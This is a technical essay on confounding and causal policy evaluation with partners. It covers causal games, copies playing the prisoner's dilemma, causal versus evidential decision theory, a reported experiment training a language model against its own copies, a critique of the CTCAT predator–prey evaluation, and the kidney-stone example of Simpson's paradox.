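| Policy B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

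If the manager draws up the packers' roster and a supervisor then picks a policy to suit the packer, the causal arrow runs from partner to policy, so the partner is a confounder and adjusting for it is correct. Half of all shifts had an experienced packer, so both policies have a causal value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the 24-point gap is entirely bias.

Suppose the manager posts the robot's policy before the packers sign up for shifts. Experienced packers prefer policy A, perhaps because it leaves them more room. The policy now affects the outcome through the partner (policy → partner → outcome). There is no backdoor path, so p(n | do(π)) equals p(n | π), and the causal values are the observed ones, 0.72 and 0.48. Adjusting for the packer would again give 0.6 for both policies, but here it would remove a real effect of the policy.

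Since a chain and a common cause can produce identical data, the evaluator cannot tell from the log which graph is right and has to find out whether the roster or the policy came first. The manager could also settle it with an experiment, by tossing a coin to choose the policy and posting the result before anyone signs up. If 80% of the A shifts still get an experienced packer, the policy attracts experienced packers.

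Both arrows can also be present at once. If policy A worked with experienced packers on 60% of its shifts in the coin-toss experiment and policy B on 40%, the causal values would be 0.64 and 0.56. Eight points of the original gap would then be an effect of the policy, and sixteen would be bias.

Even when the policy attracts its partners, the operator may not get 72% by installing policy A everywhere. If the packers come from a fixed staff, half of them experienced, A can only draw experienced packers away from B shifts. With no B shifts left, half of the A shifts would have a new packer, and the success rate would be 60%. The 72% would hold for a single shift that competes with others for packers, or for a warehouse that can recruit experienced packers from elsewhere.

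### Interventions that partners can see

A partner who stays may still change how they act. To analyze such responses, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduces causal games, which are causal graphs that include the decisions and payoffs of several agents. A second layer of the graph gives each agent's policy its own node, and an arrow from one policy to another means that the second agent considers the first agent's policy when choosing its own. Unlike the arrows in an ordinary causal graph, these can form a loop, because each agent's best policy may depend on the other's.

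The usual way to solve such a game is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, so a causal question about it may have several answers. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

In a causal game, do(π) is ambiguous until the evaluator specifies when the intervention happens. A pre-policy intervention happens before the other agents choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens after they have chosen, so their policies stay the same.

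*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives an example in which switching a leader's action from T to B benefits the leader only if the follower knows about the switch. The follower can play L or R, and T earns the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects T and plays L, which gives the leader 2. If the leader commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. If someone switches the leader to B without the follower's knowledge, the follower still plays L and the leader gets less than 2.

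If the log comes from a time when partners did not know which policy they faced, backdoor adjustment gives the policy's value under that condition. Randomizing the policy does not change this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a driverless car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving would probably come out ahead, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and drivers know that they rarely take risks, people may cut them off more often. Journeys then take longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial has no confounding, but it measures the effect of careful driving among people who have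 not learned to expect it.

During a gradual rollout, some partners may know about a new policy while others do not. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions, and show that this can matter a great deal. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. They both defect, for a total of −4. A designer then raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0 but tells only Alice. Alice now sees two equilibria, because cooperating has become a best response to cooperation. If she chooses between cooperating and defecting at random while Bob goes on defecting, the expected total falls to −4.5, so the added reward leaves the players worse off on average.

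### Partners who stay or leave

The policy can also determine how long a partner stays. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a population of agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed it. Each agent has a probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains b if its partner cooperates and an extra c if it defects, whatever the partner does. An episode lasts several rounds, and after each round a fixed rule determines whether the agent keeps its partner or gets a new one at random from the population.

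| Rule | When the pair stays together | Average result of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | Only if both cooperated | More cooperation, if the population varies enough |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | Only if both defected | More cooperation, if the population varies enough |
| Always Stay | Always | Everyone defects |
| Always Switch | Never | Everyone defects |

Under Always Stay and Always Switch, an agent's actions do not affect how cooperative its next partner will be. Defecting earns c more in every round, so the agents learn to defect.

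Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that cooperates keeps a partner with cooperation rate y with probability y. Otherwise it gets a new partner, whose average cooperation rate is the population mean m. The expected cooperation rate of its next partner is therefore the population average of y² + (1 − y)m, which works out to m + Var, where Var is the variance of cooperation rates in the population. An agent that defects always gets a new partner, with an expected rate of m. Cooperating in the first of two rounds is thus worth an extra b · Var in the second. Since cooperating costs c in each round, the total advantage of cooperating over a two-round episode is

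b · Var − 2c.

Reverse Out-for-Tat gives the same formula, because an agent that defects is more likely to be stuck with an uncooperative partner. The expected cooperation rate of the agent's next partner is m − Var if the agent defects and m if the agent cooperates.

Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%, so the variance is 0.16, and let b = 10 and c = 0.5. Cooperating in the first round raises the next partner's expected cooperation rate from 50% to 66%, which is worth 1.6. Cooperating twice costs 1, which leaves an advantage of 0.6, so the agents learn to cooperate more. If everyone cooperated half the time, the variance would be zero and there would be nothing to gain from keeping a cooperative partner.

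The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so in two-round episodes cooperation can increase only if b is more than eight times c. (Russell and colleagues state the looser condition b > 4c.) Longer episodes relax this requirement because a good partnership yields benefits over more rounds. In the model of average behavior, cooperation doesn't become universal, because the incentive to cooperate weakens as the variance falls. Russell and colleagues also model the randomness of learning and report that simulations agree with that model.

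Adjusting for the second-round partner in this game would remove the b · Var term, so defection would appear better by c in every round, even in a population where cooperation yields the higher return.

### Playing against a copy

When the partner is a copy of the agent, changing the agent's policy also changes the partner's. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. The copies cooperate with the same probability, but each draws its action independently.

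A player who cooperates with probability p, against a partner who cooperates with probability q, earns on average

pq − p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2q − p.

If q is fixed, the player does best by never cooperating. Against a copy, q equals p, so the player earns 2p − p = p and does best by always cooperating.

Both results are correct, but for different interventions. In the causal graph, the shared policy has an arrow to each copy's action, and both actions influence the payoff. Applying the do-operator to one player's action cuts the arrow from the policy to that action and does not affect the other copy. Cooperating then earns 2q − 1 and defecting earns 2q. Applying the do-operator to the shared policy changes both copies' behavior, and the value is p.

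A log of such games can produce Simpson's paradox. Suppose the log has equal numbers of games from two versions of the program, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 10%. Each version plays only against a copy of itself. The table gives a player's average payoff.

| | 90% version | 10% version | Both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the player cooperated | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
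| When the player defected | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| All games | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Cooperation looks better in the pooled log, but within each version defecting earns one point more. The version confounds the effect of a single player's action, so the evaluator should adjust for it when estimating that effect. An operator deciding which version to install should compare 0.9 with 0.1 in the bottom row. The operator should not adjust for how often the copy cooperates, because the copy's behavior is a result of the operator's choice.

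### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about how one of the copies should choose its own action. The two main theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both recommend the option with the highest expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal theory counts only how outcomes causally depend on the option. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had performed.

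The causal argument for defecting is that the player's choice cannot affect what the copy does, and defecting earns one point more either way. The evidential argument for cooperating is that a player's cooperation is evidence that programs like it cooperate, which makes it likely that the copy will too. A player who doesn't know which version it is would look at the pooled column, where cooperation leads by 0.64 to 0.36.

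The evidential recommendation depends on how uncertain the player is about its own cooperation probability. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* shows that, for these payoffs, a player who thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate under the evidential theory only if the variance of its belief about that probability is above 0.125. With the 90% and 10% versions, the variance is 0.16. If the versions cooperated 80% and 20% of the time, the variance would be 0.09, and the pooled payoffs would be 0.36 for cooperating and 0.64 for defecting. A player who knows its own probability exactly learns nothing about its copy from its own action, so both theories recommend defecting.

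Defenders of the evidential theory point out that copies that cooperate earn more than copies that defect. A causal theorist can reply that the cooperating copies earn more because of the policy they share, and that neither copy can change that policy by choosing an action now.

The evidential theory has trouble with actions that are bad news but do no harm. Someone who relied on the success rates in the original warehouse log would pick policy A, although B was better with each robot. An evidential theorist can answer that a supervisor who already knows which robot is on duty learns nothing more from choosing B. This is a good answer for that supervisor, but it is less convincing for people who don't know what is influencing them, such as Bareinboim's drunk gambler.

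An evaluator who chooses one program for both copies can usually avoid this dispute. That choice causes the behavior of both copies, so the causal theory also recommends the version that cooperates more.

### Learning when the environment depends on the policy

A program that learns from its own actions may never find the policy that the operator would choose. Bell and colleagues study environments where the reward depends on both the action taken and the agent's probability of choosing each action. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Someone who can predict the player's policy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

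Bell and colleagues turn this into a repeated problem with smaller rewards. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But at any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. An agent that estimates the value of each action and moves toward the better one will take both boxes more and more often, until it earns only 5.

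Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that learn Q-values. Suppose the agent ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimated values, and its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Then any policy it converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, so in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, only defection is ratifiable.

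In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city, Damascus or Aleppo, where he expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that almost always takes the action with the higher estimate can't follow that policy, so it never settles on one.

Learning from copies can also lead to a good policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some of these learners find the best policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. If two copies each get 2 when both choose a and 1 when both choose b, always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, so a learner may get stuck choosing b. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy.

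A reader commenting on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research explains why ordinary reinforcement learning favors the causal answer. Once the policy is fixed, the agent draws its actions at random, independently of everything else in the environment, so any difference in reward between two actions must be an effect of the actions. This fits with Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent learning online correctly estimates the causal effects of its actions. The agent also does so in Newcomb's problem, but there those effects are the wrong guide to choosing a policy. The reader notes an exception. If two copies shared their random draws, they would always choose the same action, and the learner would be rewarded for cooperating.

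One alternative is to evaluate whole policies, including the environment's response to them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across a set of possible environments. It finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent is a proof of concept for problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes, so it does not yet show that the approach works in long interactions with partners.

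### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead have the agent treat itself as part of the world. An ordinary model-based agent predicts how its environment will respond to an action, but their "embedded" agent also predicts its own actions, using a single model of itself and everything else. Its choices can then be evidence about other agents, especially if those agents came from the same base model or learned similar solutions to the same task.

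In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent reasons evidentially. It expects the copy to make the same decision it does, so it can have good reason to cooperate. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium to describe this reasoning. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. They prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their initial beliefs give some probability to the true description of the world, which includes the agents themselves.

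That condition is hard to meet because each agent has to model other agents that are modeling it. Meulemans and colleagues show that the condition can be met by idealized agents that consider every computable universe and favor the simpler ones, but no real system can do this calculation. Their result shows that cooperation between copies can be consistent with rational learning, but not that existing systems will learn to cooperate.

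### Training a language model against copies of itself

The Kimi note describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model in this kind of situation. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one, the model runs one of two market stalls and, according to the prompt, another instance of it runs the other. Each stall can hold the standard price or slash it. Most versions used the payoffs above or raised the reward for defecting alone from 2 to 10.

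The model generated 16 answers for each prompt, and the researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. They repeated this for 70 steps, until the behavior stopped changing.

All 16 answers come from the same version of the model, so they face almost the same mix of partners. Suppose 12 of them cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4) / 15 ≈ 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 24 / 15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training discourages cooperation and encourages defection. With these payoffs, defectors lead by 17/15 (about 1.13) points in every group that contains both kinds of answer. The lead would be exactly 1 if the partner mix were identical, but a defector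 meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does.

Comparing answers within a group is therefore almost the same as adjusting for the version of the model. The benefit of cooperation shows up only in comparisons between groups. Each answer scores 1 if all 16 cooperate and 0 if all 16 defect. Either way, every answer's score equals its group's average, so training treats the two groups alike.

Training shifts the model toward defection because each answer gets credit for its own payoff while the other answers' behavior stays fixed. Subtracting the group's average mainly reduces noise and doesn't cause the shift. If the model cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8, so training on the raw scores would also favor defection.

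Training pushed the model toward defection, and its average reward fell. A player earns 2q − p, where p is its own probability of cooperating and q is its partner's. Against any fixed partner, a model that cooperates less than its predecessor therefore earns more. When the partner is a copy, q equals p and the player earns p, so cooperating less lowers its reward. A self-play score can therefore fall while a score against fixed partners rises.

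Other ways of assigning credit would favor cooperation. If each player's reward were the pair's total, each would get 2 if both cooperated, 1 if only one did and 0 if neither did, so cooperating would add a point whatever the partner did. Commenters on the note also suggest making small random changes to the model's weights and testing each altered model against a copy of itself. That would compare policies instead of actions, and a version that cooperated more would score higher.

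Training also changed the model's stated views. When asked for the correct decision theory, Kimi named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often after training, based on 1,000 samples. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal theory, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy, the model answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

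After training, the model still chose the causal theory only 25% of the time on a question that mentioned a survey favoring the evidential side, up from 12% before training. Some of the training prompts also included the premise that the model's choice had no causal effect on the copy's. The causal argument starts from that premise, so the wording of the prompts, and not just the rewards, may have caused part of the change in the model's views.

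The note describes its result as an initial demonstration in a very simplified environment, designed to make the effect easy to observe. According to the note, it is very unlikely that companies train their models on such direct copies of the prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training might have a similar effect, but the pressure toward causal reasoning could be much weaker there, and other training might easily override it. The note gives no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

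## A simulated test with partners of known quality

In a simulation, an evaluator can run every policy with every partner to measure the causal values, then check whether an adjustment recovers them. This check isn't possible with a real log, where the causal values are unknown. Xing and colleagues published a simulated test of CTCAT in 2023, using a version of predator–prey, a game in which two hunters have to catch their target together.

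### The game and its players

The game takes place on a 20×20 grid where a player who leaves on one side reappears on the other. Four prey move at random, each inside its own 4×4 enclosure, and stand still when a predator is next to them. The agent under evaluation controls one predator, and its partner controls the other. Each predator has a private list of target prey. It sees its own position, the other predator's position and the closest prey. Capturing a prey takes both predators at once. A predator earns +1 for helping to capture a prey on its list, and otherwise gets −1 when the game ends, after at most 300 steps.

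Xing and colleagues used self-play to train predators with different goal lists, then froze their policies. Two of the predators, K₁ and K₂, are the known partners that supply the training data. A third, U, appears only in the final evaluation. The agent picks one of four frozen policies rather than learning its own moves. The table gives each pairing's success rate over 10 runs, with the goal lists in brackets.

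| | π₁ (prey 1, 2, 3) | π₂ (prey 2, 3) | π₃ (prey 2) | π₄ (prey 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ (prey 1, 4) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| K₂ (prey 1, 2, 3) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| U (prey 1, 2, 4) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

A pair does well when its goal lists overlap. The goal lists of all three partners include prey 1, and π₁ is the only candidate whose list also includes it, so π₁ is the best response to each partner. Under the usual assumption in ad hoc teamwork, partners with the same best response can share a type. But every policy does much better with K₂ than with K₁, so type confounding can still occur.

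### How an uneven mix changes the ranking

The agent learns from a replay buffer of interactions with 10,000 sampled partners. Xing and colleagues filled the buffer in four ways. In the even mix, all eight pairings of a policy with K₁ or K₂ are equally likely, at about 0.12 each. In the mix that favors π₂, the probability of π₁ is 0.23 with K₁ and 0.03 with K₂, and the probability of π₂ is 0.03 with K₁ and 0.23 with K₂. The pairings of π₃ and π₄ stay at 0.12. The other two mixes favor π₃ and π₄ in the same way.

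These probabilities appear to be rounded from 0.125, 0.225 and 0.025, which add up to exactly 1. On that reading, nine tenths of the π₁ episodes in a skewed mix are with the difficult partner, and nine tenths of the favored policy's episodes are with the easy one. When the mix favors π₂, the observed values are

- π₁: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.46
- π₂: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.88 ≈ 0.80

The same calculation for every mix gives these observed values:

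| Mix | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ | π₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Favors π₂ | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Favors π₃ | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Favors π₄ | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

K₁ and K₂ each make up half of the episodes in all four mixes, so the causal values are always those in the "Even" row, where π₁ leads by 21 points. Each policy also supplies a quarter of the episodes in every mix, so only the pairings change.

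Xing and colleagues conclude that the partner distribution can distort the choice of policy "arbitrarily". That is true of these four policies, but some reversals take much more skew than others. Suppose a share s of the π₁ episodes are with K₁ and the same share of a rival's episodes are with K₂. The rival overtakes π₁ once s passes about 66% for π₂, 73% for π₃ and 85% for π₄. The experiment's 90% is only just enough for π₄. By the reversal condition given earlier, a policy whose success rate never exceeded 0.40, π₁'s lowest rate, could not overtake π₁.

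### What each method chose

CTCAT ran here on a deep Q-network with memory, which estimated the value of each candidate policy. An ablation, meaning a copy of the method with one component removed, used the same network without the reweighting. Xing and colleagues also tested four existing methods for adapting to unfamiliar partners:

- LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) introduced in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from the agent's own observations. It gives the resulting summary of the partner to the policy.
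- FIAM, from the same paper, works similarly but also has access to the partner's side of the interaction during play. Papoudakis and colleagues included it to indicate the best performance that LIAM could hope for.
- MeLIBA, from *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* by Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), maintains a belief about the partner, split into a permanent character and a mental state that can change during the game.
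- ODITS, from *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* by Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), learns a description of the current "teamwork situation" in place of a fixed set of types.

Each method observed its partner for several steps, selected a policy at each step, and then used the one it had selected most often. The choices of all four baselines and the unweighted network changed with the mix of partners in the buffer. CTCAT's choices stayed consistent across the four mixes, and π₁ was the correct choice in each.

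The shift is too large to be sampling noise. Assuming one episode per sampled partner, the observed value of π₁ has a standard error of about 0.01, far smaller than its 34-point deficit when the partner mix favors π₂.

Some wrong choices of policy lower the success rate much more than others. With U, π₁ succeeds 73% of the time. Switching to π₃ lowers that to 64%, switching to π₂ to 39%, and switching to π₄ to 1%. Xing and colleagues score the methods by how often they choose the best policy, so these three mistakes count equally.

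### Watching for 5, 10 or 15 steps

In a second test, Xing and colleagues kept the mix that favors π₂ and varied how many steps the agent watched. CTCAT chose π₁ roughly 90% to 100% of the time, and the other methods roughly 30% to 50%. Watching for 15 steps instead of 5 raised this rate by about 10 percentage points for most of the other methods, but they stayed about 40 points behind CTCAT.

The agent stands still during the window so that the partner's movements aren't a reaction to the agent's current choice of policy. This avoids the problem with partner types inferred during play. The disadvantage is that the agent doesn't help its partner for those 15 steps.

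Xing and colleagues present this test as evidence that collecting more data can't solve type confounding. The claim is correct in theory, but this test doesn't examine it. A longer window gives more information about the partner in each episode. A direct test would keep the window fixed and increase the number of episodes, say from 10,000 to 100,000.

More information about the partner, in contrast, can reduce the confounding. An agent that could tell K₁ from K₂ with certainty would compare the policies separately for each partner and find π₁ better with both. Without certainty, the agent needs very strong evidence about the partner before π₁ looks better. Suppose a partner's movements are 12 times as likely from K₁ as from K₂. Among the π₁ episodes with such movements, 108 of every 109 are with K₁, so π₁ succeeds about 40.5% of the time. Among the π₂ episodes, only 12 of every 21 are with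 K₁, so π₂ succeeds about 40.6% of the time. The success rates are nearly equal, and π₁ looks better only if the evidence for K₁ is stronger than this. If the evidence favors K₂ instead, it has to reach about 53 to 1 before π₁ looks better.

This may explain why longer windows help, but only a little. A partner who heads for prey 4 must be K₁, and one who heads for prey 2 or 3 must be K₂, but either may head for prey 1. FIAM's extra access doesn't help much, because the partner's observations contain positions but not its goal list.

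Xing and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to confounding, but they didn't test whether the baselines keep improving when the agent watches for longer. They argue that it could hardly have done so, because two well-trained predators finish the game in 15.86 steps on average. But that average is for two active predators. While the agent stands still, its partner can't complete a capture alone, and the game can last 300 steps, so windows of 30 or 60 steps would have been possible.

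### Whole pairings or single results

Xing and colleagues write that, under their rule for skewing the buffer, "interactions with sub-optimal outcomes have higher chance to be sampled". Read literally, this means that a failed episode was more likely to enter the buffer than a successful one with the same policy and partner. That would be selection on the outcome, which adjusting for the partner can't correct for.

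Xing and colleagues probably selected whole pairings of policy and partner. If so, the success rates within each pairing are intact and the adjustment is valid. They give one sampling probability for each pairing, and none for successes or failures within a pairing. Their main text also says that they made partners who do well with the favored policy more likely to appear. The literal reading doesn't fit the mix that favors π₂, which is full of that policy's most successful pairing, the one with K₂.

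CTCAT's success doesn't answer the question. Suppose the sampling had also made failures under π₁ three times as likely to enter the buffer as successes. The recorded success rates of π₁ would fall to 18% with K₁ and 89% with K₂. After adjustment, its value would be about 0.54, above the 0.47 of π₂, so CTCAT would still correctly choose π₁. Reporting the success rates inside the buffer would answer the question.

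### Who knew which partner was which

CTCAT counts how often each policy appears with each partner, so its training data must label every episode as K₁ or K₂. The baselines don't use such a label. Papoudakis and colleagues state that their agent never has access to the identity of its partner's policy, in training or during play. Gu and colleagues give ODITS the full state of the game and the teammates' actions during training, and MeLIBA, by Zintgraf and colleagues, infers its beliefs from the history of the interaction. Xing and colleagues don't list partner identity among the inputs to their own versions of these methods.

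CTCAT therefore differs from the baselines both in reweighting and in having the labels. The fairest comparison is with the ablation, which has the same network and differs only in the reweighting. This comparison shows that reweighting matters, but not that CTCAT is the best way to use the labels. An evaluator who has the labels could compute each policy's success rate with each partner and average the rates, which gives 0.68 for π₁ and 0.47 for π₂ in every mix. The evaluator could also resample the buffer until it is even, or give the label to the network during training. The experiment includes none of these alternatives.

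The skewed buffer also puts the baselines in a situation their designers had avoided. Papoudakis and colleagues trained with ten fixed partner policies per game, all equally probable. Zintgraf and colleagues drew partners independently from a fixed distribution, and Gu and colleagues sampled the teammates before the agent collected its episodes with them. This sampling keeps the partner from systematically influencing which policy the agent uses at the start of an episode. Xing and colleagues argue that type confounding remains a problem for these methods because it comes from the structure of the causal graph. Their experiment supports this for methods that learn from an unevenly paired log. They created the unevenness deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a log.

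### Corrected rewards when the agent recognizes its partner

Another weakness comes from multiplying rewards inside a network that can partly recognize the partner. When the mix favors π₂, CTCAT's weight is 5 for each of the two rare pairings, π₁ with K₂ and π₂ with K₁, and 5/9 for each of the two common ones. The weights for each policy average 1 over all episodes. With rewards of +1 and −1, and ignoring discounting, the average corrected reward is then 0.36 for π₁ and −0.07 for π₂, which are the correct values.

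A network that recognizes K₁ from the window learns a separate value for that case, where the weights no longer average 1. With K₁, the true average rewards are −0.2 for π₁ and −0.9 for π₂, while the corrected rewards are −0.11 and −4.5. The ranking is right, but the gap is more than six times too large. If the game scored a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the corrected rewards would be 0.22 for π₁ and 0.25 for π₂, so the policies would appear about equal even though π₁ succeeds eight times as often with K₁.

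CTCAT's high score may therefore be partly due to the particular rewards the game assigns. To fix this, the weight should determine how much an episode counts in the network's estimate, and the reward should stay unchanged. Repeating the experiment with rewards of 1 and 0 would show how much the choice of rewards matters.

### Four fixed policies

Restricting the agent to four frozen policies gives the test a known right answer and every method the same options. It also leaves out much of what makes ad hoc teamwork hard. LIAM, MeLIBA and ODITS normally learn how to act and adjust each action to the partner. Here they only choose one policy per game, using stored data, so an adapted method can do badly for reasons unrelated to confounding. The even mix helps check for this because the observed and causal values agree there.

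With labeled partners and fixed policies, the problem reduces to estimating the eight success rates for K₁ and K₂. Even the rarest pairing should occur about 250 times in the 10,000 interactions, which is enough to estimate its rate. The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold. It does not test partners whose labels are wrong, pairings that never occur, or policies that keep changing while the agent learns. Xing and colleagues mention larger teams and communication between players as subjects for future work.

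### Later work

A literature search in December 2026 found no replication of the predator–prey experiment and no later test of CTCAT by other researchers. Some newer studies address related problems.

The closest work is by Zorzi and colleagues, who also choose among fixed candidate policies using recorded episodes. Their method estimates a single type for each teammate, the one that best explains its actions across all the training episodes. It also assumes that teammates behave the same way whichever policy the agent follows. The candidates therefore face the same partners, and there is no uneven mix to correct.

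In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained an agent against the least favorable distribution of partners. In cooking and other tasks, it was more robust than agents trained by self-play or as best responses. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) built a large set of partners for the cooking game Overcooked-V2, so that researchers can control how test partners differ from training partners. Both studies address which partners an agent should prepare for, a problem closer to covariate shift than to type confounding.

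## Two real data sets in which the totals mislead

In the predator–prey test, Xing and colleagues chose how unevenly to pair policies with partners. They also ran CTCAT on two historical data sets in which the pairing was already uneven, one of kidney-stone patients and one of magazine subscribers. In the first, the patients correspond to partners and the operation to the policy. In the second, the subscribers correspond to partners and the month to the policy.

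### Kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Xing and colleagues use two of the treatments. In open surgery, the surgeon exposes the kidney. In percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which they call "closed surgery", the surgeon operates through a small incision.

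| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Closed surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Closed surgery has better results than open surgery overall but worse results for each stone size, another case of Simpson's paradox. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the closed-surgery patients.

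To adjust for stone size, we need the share of each size among all 700 patients. There were 357 patients with small stones, or 51%, so the adjusted success rates are

- open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83
- closed surgery: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

The even split between small and large stones depends on the study having 350 patients in each group, and a hospital's patients may have a different mix. But open surgery stays between 4.3 and 6.4 percentage points ahead with any mix of sizes.

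These well-known data are only weak evidence for open surgery. Open surgery's adjusted lead is 5.4 points with a standard error of about 3.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 12. Closed surgery's 4.6-point lead in the totals is no more certain. Even if stone size was the only confounder, 700 patients are too few to show which operation removed stones more reliably.

Success after three months is also only one of the outcomes that matter. Charig and colleagues estimated that open surgery cost the health service £3,500 and closed surgery £1,861. If the adjusted rates are correct, choosing open over closed surgery would cost about £30,000 for each additional success. A third treatment, which Xing and colleagues leave out, breaks up stones with shock waves from outside the body. It succeeded in 92% of 328 patients and cost £1,789, but that 92% is also an observed rate, so it has the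 same weakness as the other totals.

### How patients came to have each operation

Adjusting for stone size assumes that size influenced which operation a patient had. According to *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018), doctors tried to avoid open surgery, because of its risk of complications, unless the stones were very large. The counts alone can't confirm this.

Bottou points out that trusting the divided table also means assuming the success rates for each stone size would stay the same if doctors chose procedures differently. That assumption is safe only if the patients who had one procedure do not differ from those who had the other in anything else that affects success.

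That condition may not hold. In the *British Medical Journal* in 1994, Julious and Mullee date the open operations to 1972–1980 and the closed ones to 1980–1985. If surgical skill or aftercare improved over those years, the improvement explains part of the difference in results between the operations. Adjusting for the period wouldn't help, because each period contains only one operation. The dates also make Bottou's explanation less certain, since a doctor in 1975 was not choosing between these two operations. Perhaps the gentler operation attracted patients with small stones who would previously have gone without surgery. The rates for each stone size would still compare similar patients, but the operation would have influenced who came to the hospital.

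Bottou gives the availability of an experienced surgeon as an example of a missing confounder. Suppose experience raises the success rate of either operation by 20 percentage points. Open surgery's lead would then disappear if, among patients with stones of the same size, experienced surgeons' share of the open operations were 27 points higher than their share of the closed ones. Stone size affects the success rate by about as much, and its distribution differs between the operations by 52 points, so a hidden factor about half as unevenly distributed would be enough to erase the lead.

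Choosing the operation at random would remove this doubt. A trial would need about 850 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points, which is more than the 1986 study had in both groups combined.

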